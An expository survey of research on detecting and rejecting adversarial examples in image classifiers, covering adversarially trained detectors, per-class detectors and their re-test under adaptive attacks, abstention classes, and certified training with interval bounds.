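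The test attacks also resembled the training attacks. The selective attack comes from the same paper as the orthogonal one and pursues the same two aims, and Lapid and colleagues used the same norm throughout. They acknowledge that the detectors may not withstand attacks under L2 or L1. They say the method doesn't reduce accuracy because the classifier is unchanged, but a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images is still a drawback. Training takes a lot of computation, so they used only 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two of the three researchers worked at DeepKeep, an AI security company, and all the scores come from the researchers' own tests.

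### Detectors that skip this training

A year later, two of the three RADAR researchers worked on a detector that needs no adversarial examples. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, argued that adversarial training has to be repeated for each new threat. Their detector, U-CAN, attaches small auxiliary networks to the inner layers of a frozen classifier. Each network compresses a layer's activations into a short vector scaled to length 1. Training on clean images moves this vector towards a learned centre for the image's class and away from the centres of the other classes.

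The loss comes from ArcFace, a method for face recognition. If θ is the angle between an image's vector and the centre of its class, training replaces the cosine of θ with the cosine of θ + m. The default margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If a vector lies 40 degrees from the correct centre and 60 degrees from a wrong one, the loss treats the 40 degrees as 69, so training keeps pulling the vector in even though it is already closer to the correct centre. Clean images end up in tight, widely separated clusters, and an altered image that falls between them should stand out.

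An existing detector then takes the new vectors as input. The best combination used the SVMs of Sotgiu and colleagues. Mizrahi and colleagues tested it on three datasets, three classifiers and three attacks (PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack), each with budgets of 8 and 16. The SVMs averaged an F1 score of 90.1 with U-CAN and 78.3 without it. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the true positive rate, and a perfect score is 100.

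Under adaptive attack, U-CAN's average F1 score fell to 70.0, which is close to useless. On a balanced test set, flagging every image scores 66.7, because it catches every attack but half the alarms are false. A detector that flagged 95% of adversarial images and 76% of clean ones would score 70. U-CAN scored below 67 in four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and its best score was 80.6. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that maximised F1 separately for each test, which an operator can't do without knowing the attack.

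Other researchers designed the adaptive attack for detectors that compare an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours, not for U-CAN. It moves an image's activations towards those of clean images in the nearest wrong class. Mizrahi and colleagues expected it to work on the SVMs too, because both kinds of detector rely on well-separated classes. A nearest-neighbour detector without U-CAN did slightly better under this attack, with an average of 71.2. The clean clusters made U-CAN better at detecting fixed attacks, but an attacker can also aim for the middle of a wrong cluster.

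*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) aims to keep a detector that takes activations as input usable after the operator replaces the classifier. The detector condenses the activations at four depths into four vectors, links the vectors by similarity, and uses a small network on the resulting graph to decide whether the image is adversarial. For a new classifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the graph network and train only the layers that translate the new activations into a form it can use. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one.

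The detectors were trained on PGD attacks against the classifier alone but tested with four attacks that also targeted the detector. On average, the transferred detector had a larger area under the curve than one trained from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when there was little data. The comparison is between two detectors that had the same kind of training, so it does not show that either can withstand an adaptive attack.

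### A second classifier as the detector

In November 2026 Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, returned to training against the detector, but with a detector that outputs classes. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. The classifier then stays frozen, while the verifier learns to give altered images their original labels. The suspicion score of an image $x$ is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_g(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

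where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label and $\pi_g$ the probability that the verifier gives to that label. Suppose the classifier calls an altered truck an airplane. If the verifier gives airplane a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95 and the system rejects the image. To get it accepted, the attacker has to make the verifier favour airplane too. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images.

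For each training image with the true label $y$, the attack picks a wrong label $r$ and takes seven PGD steps, within an L-infinity budget of 8, to find an image $u$ that minimises

$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,G(u, r)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The first term pushes the classifier $f$ towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier $g$ away from the true one. $G$ is a penalty that makes the classifier's activations resemble those of clean images in class $r$.

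The tests used 1,000 altered images per run, all of which had fooled the classifier, and measured how many the verifier accepted. The L-infinity attack used 80 steps within a budget of 8, and the L2 attack was a Carlini-Wagner type with a radius of 3.0 on the unit scale.

| Data | Area under the curve, L-infinity | Flagged at a 1% false positive rate, L-infinity | Accepted, L-infinity | Accepted, L2 |
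|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 22% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 25% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 29% | 51% | 38% |

STL-10 is a set of larger photographs, 96 by 96 pixels, in ten classes. The results are much worse than RADAR's despite the smaller budget, but they are probably more trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, two other L-infinity attacks that were not used in training gave almost the same results as PGD, with 57.1% and 57.5% of images accepted. This agreement makes it less likely that the three attacks missed many solutions, although all three used gradients and the same budget.

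The training helped. Without it, the area under the curve on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in a single comparison, and the share of accepted images rose from 54% to 99.8%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four other detectors, each through its own score, and these accepted 97% to 100% of the images. The activation penalty $G$ hurt detection. A verifier trained without it accepted 51% of the CIFAR-10 images instead of 57%, but was less accurate on clean images.

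The hardened verifier is still a weak filter. If 100 of 100,000 CIFAR-10 inputs were attacks, then at a 1% false positive rate it would catch about 22 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

The L2 attacker was allowed larger changes, so the L2 result may not be purely a failure to generalise to a new norm. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so a radius of 3.0 permits a total change 1.7 times as large. The size of the allowed change may also explain why the verifier did better on STL-10. A full-resolution STL-10 photograph has nine times as many values, so a radius of 3.0 amounts to an average change of about 5 per value, compared with 14 on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training on several norms and attacks at once. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues had also left training detectors to catch many kinds of attack for future work.

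## Did one adversarially trained detector per class hold up?

Metzen and colleagues hardened a single detector for altered images of every class. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019) gave each class its own detector in *GAT*. They first called the method asymmetrical adversarial training and later renamed it generative adversarial training (GAT).

Suppose a classifier that normally gets clean pictures right labels a picture as a cat. The picture is either a real cat or something else that an attacker altered to get that label. The cat detector learns to tell these two cases apart. Each class has its own detector, and the system uses the one that matches the classifier's label.

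Each detector has an easier task than Metzen's because it doesn't have to detect whether an image was altered. If the classifier still classifies an altered image of a cat as a cat, the alteration does no harm, and the cat detector may accept the image.

### The training objective

The detector for class $k$ outputs a number $d_k(x)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means a real member of the class. Training minimises

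$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(d_k(x+\delta),\, 0\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Bigl[L\bigl(d_k(x),\, 1\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy. The first term penalises the detector for giving a high score to an image from another class after PGD has changed it, within the allowed limit, to make that score as high as possible. The second term penalises low scores on clean images from class $k$.

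Training adversarially perturbs only images from outside the class, which is the asymmetry in the method's original name. An attacker who wants the system to accept a false "cat" has to start with an image of something else. If the attacker starts with a real cat and the classifier keeps its label, the system either accepts a correct answer or rejects the picture, and Yin and colleagues count both as proper handling. But the cat detector never learns to accept slightly altered cats, so someone who only wants to disrupt the system could try to get legitimate pictures rejected.

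The asymmetry also allows very large perturbation budgets. Yin and colleagues trained one of their MNIST models with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any digit into a grey square. A detector can learn to reject the square even though no classifier could recover the original label.

An earlier form of the objective had a constraint. The system consults detector $k$ only when the classifier $f$ outputs $k$, so the attack in the first term needs to consider only changes for which $f(x+\delta) = k$. That condition makes the search harder, and Yin and colleagues dropped it, because

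$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\; f(x+\delta)=k} L\bigl(d_k(x+\delta), 0\bigr) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(d_k(x+\delta), 0\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is a maximum over a larger set of changes, so it cannot be smaller than the left-hand side. Suppose the cat detector's highest score is 0.6 among the changes that make the classifier output "cat", which gives a loss of 0.92. Among all allowed changes, its highest score is 0.9, which gives a loss of 2.30. If training lowers the second loss to 0.5, the first is also 0.5 or lower.

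Yin and colleagues also replaced the classifier's predictions on the training images with the true labels, since a classifier can fit its training set almost perfectly. After these two steps, the classifier no longer appears in the objective, and the same ten detectors can work with any classifier. The drawback is that the detectors use some of their capacity to reject images that the classifier would never have passed to them.

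### Two ways to use the detectors

In the first use, which Yin and colleagues call integrated, a standard classifier labels the input. The detector for that label then accepts or rejects the input by comparing its logit, $h_k(x)$, with a threshold.

The second use, called generative, needs no separate classifier. All ten detectors score the image, the highest score determines the label, and the system rejects the image if even that score is below the threshold. Yin and colleagues justify this by treating each detector as a model of what images of its class look like:

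$$p(x \mid k) = \frac{e^{h_k(x)}}{Z_k}$$

$Z_k$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 over all possible images, and nobody can compute it for a neural network. If the constants are equal and the classes equally common, Bayes' rule reduces to picking the class with the highest $h_k$. Assuming equal constants was a guess at the time, but it later turned out to be harmless on CIFAR-10. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) learned a correction for each class from data. The corrections were at most 0.07 in either direction and changed the accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

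The integrated use keeps the classifier's accuracy on clean images, except for those the detector rejects. But a standard classifier has almost no resistance to attack, so robustness depends almost entirely on one detector. In the generative use, the attacker has to raise the output of a wrong class's detector above both the threshold and the output of the true class's detector.

### The original results

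Yin and colleagues first attacked the detectors one at a time. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the ten detectors had areas under the curve from 0.994 to 0.9997. For the first two detectors, the area barely changed when the attack took 2,000 steps instead of 200.

CIFAR-10 was harder. Yin and colleagues started with copies of an ordinary classifier with 95% accuracy and trained them as detectors on PGD attacks, with 10 steps for a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale and 40 steps for the usual budget of 8. The areas ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 at the smaller budget, and from 0.79 for cats to 0.96 for automobiles at the usual one. At the usual budget, the detectors for birds, deer and dogs scored around 0.85, while those for vehicles scored above 0.92.

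An attacker who accepts any wrong label can target whichever detector is weakest on a given image. If each of nine detectors for the wrong classes accepted 5% of altered images, and their mistakes were independent, an attacker who tried all nine would succeed 37% of the time. Good scores for single detectors are therefore weak evidence that the whole system is robust.

One side experiment bears on detectors such as RADAR, whose designers used attack steps of nearly half the budget. Yin and colleagues trained two airplane detectors with a budget of 2, one on attacks with steps of 0.5 and the other on attacks with steps of 1. Against ten steps of 0.5, the detector trained with steps of 1 did better, with an area of 0.997 compared with 0.987. Against 40 steps of 0.1, its area fell to 0.885, while the other's was 0.989, so its weakness showed only under the finer attack.

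The main result for the whole system was the mean L2 distortion an attack needed when the threshold rejected 5% of clean images. The baseline was the best detector Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, which runs a classifier repeatedly with random units switched off.

| Detector | Data | Mean L2 distortion | Same total spread evenly, per value (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector | MNIST | 3.68 | 34 |
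| Ten detectors, trained at 0.3 | MNIST | 4.40 | 40 |
| Ten detectors, trained at 0.5 | MNIST | 5.65 | 51 |
| Best earlier detector | CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Ten detectors, trained at 8 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 7 |

All of the new figures are for the generative use of the detectors. The increase on MNIST is large, and a distortion of 5.65 is plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, the attack still needed a distortion of less than 1.74, which is what changing every value by 8 would produce.

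The figures depend on how good the search was. For the 5.65 model, the search found an accepted wrong answer for only 94.55% of images, even though it had no fixed limit on the size of the change, which suggests that it sometimes got stuck. A better search could only lower the required distortion. Yin and colleagues also chose their CIFAR-10 detectors by test-set performance, and say they therefore make no claim about how well the method generalises.

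They also compared the systems with the adversarially trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, which must label every image. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 87.35% accuracy on clean images and 46.9% under attack at a budget of 8. The generative system had similar error rates. The integrated system could match the clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier but made many more errors under attack. On MNIST, raising the test budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the classifier's error from 8% to 94%, while the generative system, also trained at 0.3, remained robust.

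These tests included attacks on the classifier and detectors together. Yin and colleagues first adapted Carlini and Wagner's merged function $G$, but the search stalled with the classifier's logit hovering around zero and the detectors still rejecting the image. They got better results by trying to fool the classifier while it was still right, and otherwise raising the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes.

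### The re-test

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke or weakened all thirteen defences they re-examined from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the defences' designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence with one detector per class to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

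There were good reasons to expect the detectors to hold up. They are ordinary networks with no components that would hide gradients, and their designers had attacked them separately and as part of the full system. An attack with no limit on the size of the change also turned images into recognisable members of the detector's class. Perturbations made to fool ordinary networks look like noise, so this suggested that the detectors had learned what the classes look like.

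The problem was in the second aim of the designers' attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as raising the scores of all the wrong detectors. Strictly, the formula follows whichever wrong detector scores highest at the moment. In either case, the attack can work on a detector that the system never consults. Here are two invented results of attacking a cat picture in the integrated use, with a threshold of 0:

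| Altered picture | Classifier's label | Dog detector | Bird detector | Value the designers' attack maximises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | −3 | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| B | dog | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | accepted as dog |

Only picture B defeats the system, but the attack ranks picture A higher. From A, it would keep raising the bird detector's score, using up the perturbation budget while the dog detector still rejects the picture.

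The attack on the generative system had a similar fault, because it maximised the highest wrong-class score and ignored the true class's score. Suppose the cat, dog and bird detectors give a cat image scores of 4, 2 and −1. Adding 3 to each score raises the value the attack maximises from 2 to 5, but the system still classifies the image as a cat.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always brings the attack closer to success. If the designers' loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser with an unlimited budget could maximise it and end up with an image that the system classifies correctly. A tester can check for this before running anything by asking whether the image with the highest possible loss would have to be a successful attack. Five of the thirteen re-tested defences illustrate the theme of loss consistency.

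Yin and colleagues' own results included some evidence of the problem. On CIFAR-10, they also attacked the generative system with two standard losses that take the true class's score into account. These attacks were more effective than the one using their chosen loss when the threshold accepted more than 90% of clean images, as an operator would want. At such lenient thresholds, many altered images score high enough to pass, so which detector scores highest matters more.

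### The replacement attack

Tramèr and colleagues rejected the obvious fix for attacking the integrated system, which is to fool the classifier and then raise the score of the detector for whatever label it gives. The label can change during the search, and if it goes from dog to bird, the work on the dog detector is wasted.

They fixed a target class $t$ in advance instead. With $z_i$ for the classifier's logits, the attack maximises

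$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') & \text{while this lead is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line makes the classifier output the target class by a small margin $\kappa$, so that the next step doesn't immediately undo the change. The second line then raises the output of the target's detector and ignores the other detectors. The attack doesn't try to make the classifier any more confident, because the defence ignores its confidence.

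For the generative system, the detectors' scores replace the classifier's logits in the first line. The attack raises the target class's detector score until it is the highest, then keeps raising it to get it over the threshold.

The attack ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. It targeted the trained CIFAR-10 detectors that Yin and colleagues had released, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The perturbation budget was 8, and the threshold rejected 5% of clean images.

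| Use | Robust accuracy, designers' attack | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier checked by a detector | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system either rejects or classifies correctly. The attacker succeeds on the rest, so the attacker's success rate rose from 70% to 89% in the first case and from 45% to 63% in the second.

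The re-test changed both the loss and the number of attempts without separating their effects. The designers had used 20 steps for their CIFAR-10 classification results, while the re-test used 900 over nine targets. Longer searches alone probably explain little of the difference, because raising the number of steps from 40 to 500 had lowered the airplane detector's area under the curve only from 0.923 to 0.920. Trying every target matters more because it lets the attacker find the weakest detector for each picture.

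### A partial failure

Nine of every ten attacks on the integrated system succeeded, so the detectors added little to the standard classifier. The generative system kept 37% accuracy under attack, which Tramèr and colleagues note is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. Its ten networks were less robust, even with the option of rejecting images, than the single network Yin and colleagues used for comparison, which had 46.9% accuracy and never rejected an image. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were attacks, 63 would get past the generative system, and it would reject about 5,000 clean images.

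Even so, this was not a complete defeat like those of 2017. Training on strong attacks with small steps had given the detectors some real resistance. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and restarted the search from ten random points, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They thought a much better attack was unlikely, both for this reason and because the defence and their attack are simple. Their argument is reasonable but not a proof, and they left finding a stronger attack, especially on the generative system, as an open exercise. The figures of 11% and 37% are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

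The separate classifier explains much of the difference between the two uses. An attacker can make a standard classifier output almost any label with a small change to the input, which leaves nearly the whole perturbation budget for fooling the target class's detector. Once the input is misclassified, the system doesn't use the true class's detector.

Tramèr and colleagues suggested training all the detectors on altered versions of every input. In the original method, an altered cat serves as a negative example for the dog and bird detectors, but the cat detector is never trained on altered cats. An attacker can therefore lower the cat detector's score with a small change, and the dog detector then needs only a modest score to exceed it. If the cat detector also learned to give altered cats a high score, the attacker would have to overcome both detectors. This should help the generative system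 most, because in the integrated system the cat detector plays no part once the classifier has labelled the input a dog.

### Later versions

The last version of *GAT*, from October 2022, refers readers to the re-test for a thorough evaluation in a footnote. But its abstract still describes a method that can withstand norm-limited attackers with full access, and its tables still give the distortions of 5.65 and 1.5.

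*Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) used the same kind of binary training to generate images, building on the finding that attacking a detector produces recognisable pictures of its class. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined image generation with robust classification in one model and applied it to ImageNet.

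The other direction was classification without rejection. In December 2022, Yin wrote that the original generative classifier had been ten times larger than an ordinary robust classifier and still performed much worse. The new version used detectors small enough that all ten together were about the size of the ordinary classifier it was compared with. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale, it gave these results:

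| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small detectors | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Ordinary adversarially trained classifier | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The detectors' advantage grew with larger test budgets. The 72% robust accuracy is not comparable with the earlier 37%, because it was measured at a much smaller perturbation budget and with a system that labels every image.

Yin also tried the suggestion from the re-test to attack images from inside the class as well as outside it. The one detector tested this way became more robust but performed worse on clean images. The method still needs one detector per class, and Yin acknowledged that it does not scale easily to problems with many classes.

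The 2.1-point advantage in robust accuracy is uncertain, however. Yin credits the attack to Tramèr and colleagues, but the formula leaves out part of theirs, the lead of the wrong class's detector over the true class's. For each wrong class, it looks for the change that gives that class's detector the highest score, and then it keeps the highest-scoring of the nine images. For a picture of a cat, it would choose an image that scores 5 on the dog detector and 6 on the cat detector over one that scores 3 and 2, although only the second fools the classifier. The new test therefore repeats part of the original mistake, and a consistent loss might reduce or remove the advantage.

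## What does an extra class achieve when trained against the worst case?

The extra class of Grosse and colleagues learned from a stored set of attacks on an earlier network, and Carlini and Wagner got past it on every MNIST image they tried. Later researchers kept the extra output but changed the training. At every step they search for the allowed change that does the most damage to the current network, and they train on the result. An image is safe if every allowed version of it either keeps its true label or lands in the extra class. With $Z$ for the logits, $y$ for the true class and $a$ for the extra class, this means that for every change $\delta$ within the budget and every wrong class $k$,

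$$\max\bigl(Z(x+\delta)_y,\; Z(x+\delta)_a\bigr) > Z(x+\delta)_k$$

A network with an extra class may classify a slightly altered cat as a cat and reject a heavily altered one. An ordinary robust classifier has a harder task because it must give the true class the highest score for every allowed change. But a network that rejects everything would meet the extra-class condition, so training also has to reward correct labels on clean images.

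### Training on attacks

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, called their version Combined Abstention Robustness Learning. Ordinary adversarial training penalises a network by $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the true class of the altered image. They wanted a penalty that stays low if either the true class or the extra class has a high probability, and tried two:

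$$\ell^{(1)} = -\log(p_y + p_a), \qquad \ell^{(2)} = (-\log p_y)(-\log p_a)$$

Suppose the network assigns an altered truck 10% for truck, 85% for the extra class and 5% for everything else. The ordinary penalty is 2.30, but $\ell^{(1)}$ is 0.05 and $\ell^{(2)}$ is 0.37. If the 85% goes to airplane instead and the extra class gets 5%, $\ell^{(1)}$ rises to 1.90 and $\ell^{(2)}$ to 6.90. The full loss adds the usual cross-entropy on the clean image and a small term that discourages sharp changes in the logits. A factor λ sets how much the altered images count.

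Directly maximising the new penalties often failed to find the worst altered image because the gradient gave the search too little guidance. Laidlaw and Feizi instead maximised the highest wrong-class logit minus the larger of the true-class and extra-class logits. This search tended to find images in narrow gaps between the region where the network answers correctly and the region where it rejects. Long steps jumped over the gaps, so they shortened the steps as the search went on. A second search, which ignored the extra class at first and introduced it gradually, tended to find images on the far side of the rejection region. Networks trained against one search were weak against the other, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between the two at random during training.

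For comparison, they took an adversarially trained classifier and made it reject any input whose label PGD could change within a small radius. The table shows some CIFAR-10 results with an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last column is the share of images that an attack can alter so that the model accepts and misclassifies them.

| System | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Fooled under attack |
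|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Same, rejects within radius 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Same, rejects within radius 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Extra class, $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| Extra class, $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Extra class, $\ell^{(2)}$, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

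The extra class is only slightly better than the radius check at the same level of robustness. Its real advantage may be larger, because it was tested against six attacks and the radius check against only one. It also takes much less computation, because the radius check requires running an attack on every input. The gain was clearer on MNIST, where, at 98.4% clean accuracy, attacks succeeded on 3.8% of images with the extra class and 8.0% with plain adversarial training.

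The same image may count as a failure in both the clean and attacked columns, because an attacker may be able to get a wrong answer accepted for an image that the network rejects when clean. The table doesn't show how many images fail in both. Robust error with rejection counts an image once if it fails in either way. For the network with λ = 1/2, it could be anywhere from 35.6% to 62.5%, compared with 50.9% for adversarial training without rejection, so we can't tell from the table whether the extra class reduced the total number of failures.

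### Proving that no attack works

These results depend on the attacks having found the worst case, and earlier detectors had looked robust until someone found stronger attacks. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained an extra class using a proof instead of attacks. They built on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every activation that is guaranteed to contain its value under any allowed change to the input. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is still at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

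Take an invented image with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The next layer has two neurons:

$$n_1 = 10x_1 - 10x_2, \qquad n_2 = 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 8$$

The clean image gives both neurons a value of 2. Each pixel can move each neuron by up to 10 × 0.1 = 1, so both neurons must lie between 0 and 4. ReLU would turn negative bounds into zero, but here it changes nothing. In a real network, the centres of the ranges pass through a layer like ordinary activations, and the half-widths pass through it with every weight made positive:

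$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much work as running it twice.

The ranges are safe but too wide. To bring $n_1$ down to 0, an attacker has to lower the first pixel and raise the second as far as possible, and $n_2$ is then 2, not 4. IBP ignores this link and allows $n_1 = 0$ and $n_2 = 4$ together, and the excess width builds up from layer to layer. In a small example from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), a wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, so the network is robust there, but IBP cannot prove it because the interval bound allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6.

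The two-pixel network now has three outputs. The true class scores $1 + n_1 - n_2$, the extra class scores $0.5 + n_2 - n_1$, and the only wrong class always scores 0.

| Neurons ($n_1$, $n_2$) | True class | Extra class | Average of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image (2, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | correct |
| Second pixel raised to 0.5 (1, 3) | −1 | 2.5 | 0.75 | rejected |
| Corner of the ranges (0, 4) | −3 | 4.5 | 0.75 | rejected |
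| Corner of the ranges (4, 0) | 5 | −3.5 | 0.75 | correct |

Neither the true class nor the extra class beats the wrong class everywhere, so a proof that relies on only one of them fails. But any change that lowers one score raises the other, keeping their average at 0.75. At least one of the two classes therefore always scores 0.75 or more, and the image is safe.

Any weighted average works the same way. If $m_y$ and $m_a$ are the leads of the true and extra classes over a wrong class, then for any weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

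$$\max(m_y, m_a) \ge \eta\, m_y + (1-\eta)\, m_a$$

The right-hand side is linear in the last hidden layer, so its lowest value over the ranges comes from setting each neuron to its lower bound if its coefficient is positive and to its upper bound if it is negative. The verifier chooses the weight that maximizes this lowest value. If the maximum is above zero for every wrong class, no attack within the budget can succeed. Sheikholeslami and colleagues found the best weight exactly with a sorting procedure.

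A weight of 1 gives the ordinary proof for a classifier without an extra class, so the extra class can only add to the images that can be certified for a given network. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, averaging with the best weight gives the exact minimum over the ranges, so all the looseness comes from the ranges.

Training combines three losses. The first trains the network to give altered images their true labels, the second to give them either the true label or the extra class, and the third is the usual loss on clean images. The first two use interval bounds instead of attacks, so the network learns to keep the intervals narrow enough for the proof.

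Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) compared the method with certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Certified error is the share of images for which the proof fails. Clean error includes rejected clean images.

| Method | Clean error, budget 8 | Certified error, budget 8 | Clean error, budget 16 | Certified error, budget 16 |
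|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no extra class | 50.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| IBP with tighter bounds in training | 54.0% | 66.9% | 66.1% | 76.8% |
| One extra class | 55.6% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| Several extra classes | 56.7% | 61.5% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| Several extra classes, tighter verifier | 56.7% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 62.8% |

Compared with plain IBP, the extra class lowered certified error by 4.8 points at a budget of 8 but raised clean error by 5.1. At a budget of 16, it lowered certified error by 10.2 points and clean error by 2.6. An extra class is most useful at large budgets, where keeping the true label is hardest.

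The comparison favors the extra classes, though, because a rejected clean image counts as a clean error but not as a certified one. That is why certified error at a budget of 16 is lower than clean error in the last two rows. Without an extra class, every clean error is also a certified error. Counting an image as an error if it fails either measure would raise the last row's certified error from 62.8% to at least 66.3%.

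The absolute error rates are also high. At a budget of 8, the network with one extra class fails on 55.6% of clean images, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 54.2% wrong under attack and far fewer wrong on clean images. The PGD-trained network's robustness is not proven, but few operators would accept such a high clean error to get a proof.

### Several extra classes

Baharlouei and colleagues argued that one extra class may not cover every region where adversarial images fall. In their example, each input is a single number, with clean inputs clustered around 0 and adversarial ones around −10 and +10. Two thirds of all inputs are adversarial. A network with no hidden layer and one extra class can only make a single cut. If it cuts at 5, it misses the adversarial inputs near −10, and its error is about 34%. With two extra classes, it can cut at both −5 and 5, and the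 error falls to about 0.5%.

A deeper network could replace several extra classes with one, since an added layer can merge several outputs, but each layer loosens the interval bounds. In a test on 400 points, a two-layer network with two extra classes certified 14 points through those classes and failed on 13, while an equivalent three-layer network with one extra class certified 8 and failed on 21.

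Adding more extra classes does not always help. If both cuts in the example start near 5, the two classes reject the same inputs, and no small shift of either cut reduces the error, so the inputs around −10 keep getting through. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. They also saw it on CIFAR-10, where a shallow network improved as the number of extra classes rose from one to four, then got worse, and did worse with ten than with one. The weights in the average show how much each extra class contributes to the proofs, so they added a training penalty that applies whenever a class's average weight falls below a floor. With the penalty, results stayed about the same from four extra classes to ten.

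They report a gain of more than 5 points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a single extra class. For the deep networks in the table, the gain with the same interval bounds is 2.2 points at a budget of 8 and 3.4 at 16. The rest comes from β-CROWN, a slower verifier that splits the ranges of uncertain neurons at zero and bounds each case separately. In another test, PGD fooled 60.3% of images at a budget of 8, which exceeds the certified upper bound of 57.6%. The clean errors differ slightly (56.4% and 56.7%), so these may be two different networks. If they are the same network, one of the figures is wrong or rejections were counted differently.

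### Counting the cost of a rejection

None of these measures penalizes rejecting an altered image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign it could have read. Someone then has to step in, so an attacker who only wants to cause trouble has succeeded.

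An existing method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), can reject images after very small changes. It trains a network to be unsure about altered images and rejects inputs with low confidence. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy when rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, or about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

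Chen and colleagues charge 1 for an accepted wrong answer and a smaller amount for a rejection, depending on the size $r$ of the change. One of their formulas is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t$$

With a budget of 8 and $t = 2$, the loss is 0.77 for rejecting an image changed by 1 and 0.06 for rejecting one changed by 6. For each image, the attacker picks the outcome with the highest loss, and the total robust loss is the average over all images.

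Their defence is a radius check like the one Laidlaw and Feizi used as a baseline. Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. Suppose the budget is 8, every clean image is at least 6 from the classifier's boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2 of the boundary. An image changed by less than 4 is still more than 2 away, so it keeps the right label. An image changed by 8 can get at most 2 past the boundary, so the system rejects it if it crosses. Without rejection, an attacker could fool the classifier on every image between 6 and 8 from the boundary.

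A classifier that resists changes of up to 4 can be turned into a system that never accepts a wrong answer for changes of up to 8, by rejecting any input within 4 of a decision boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves a converse.

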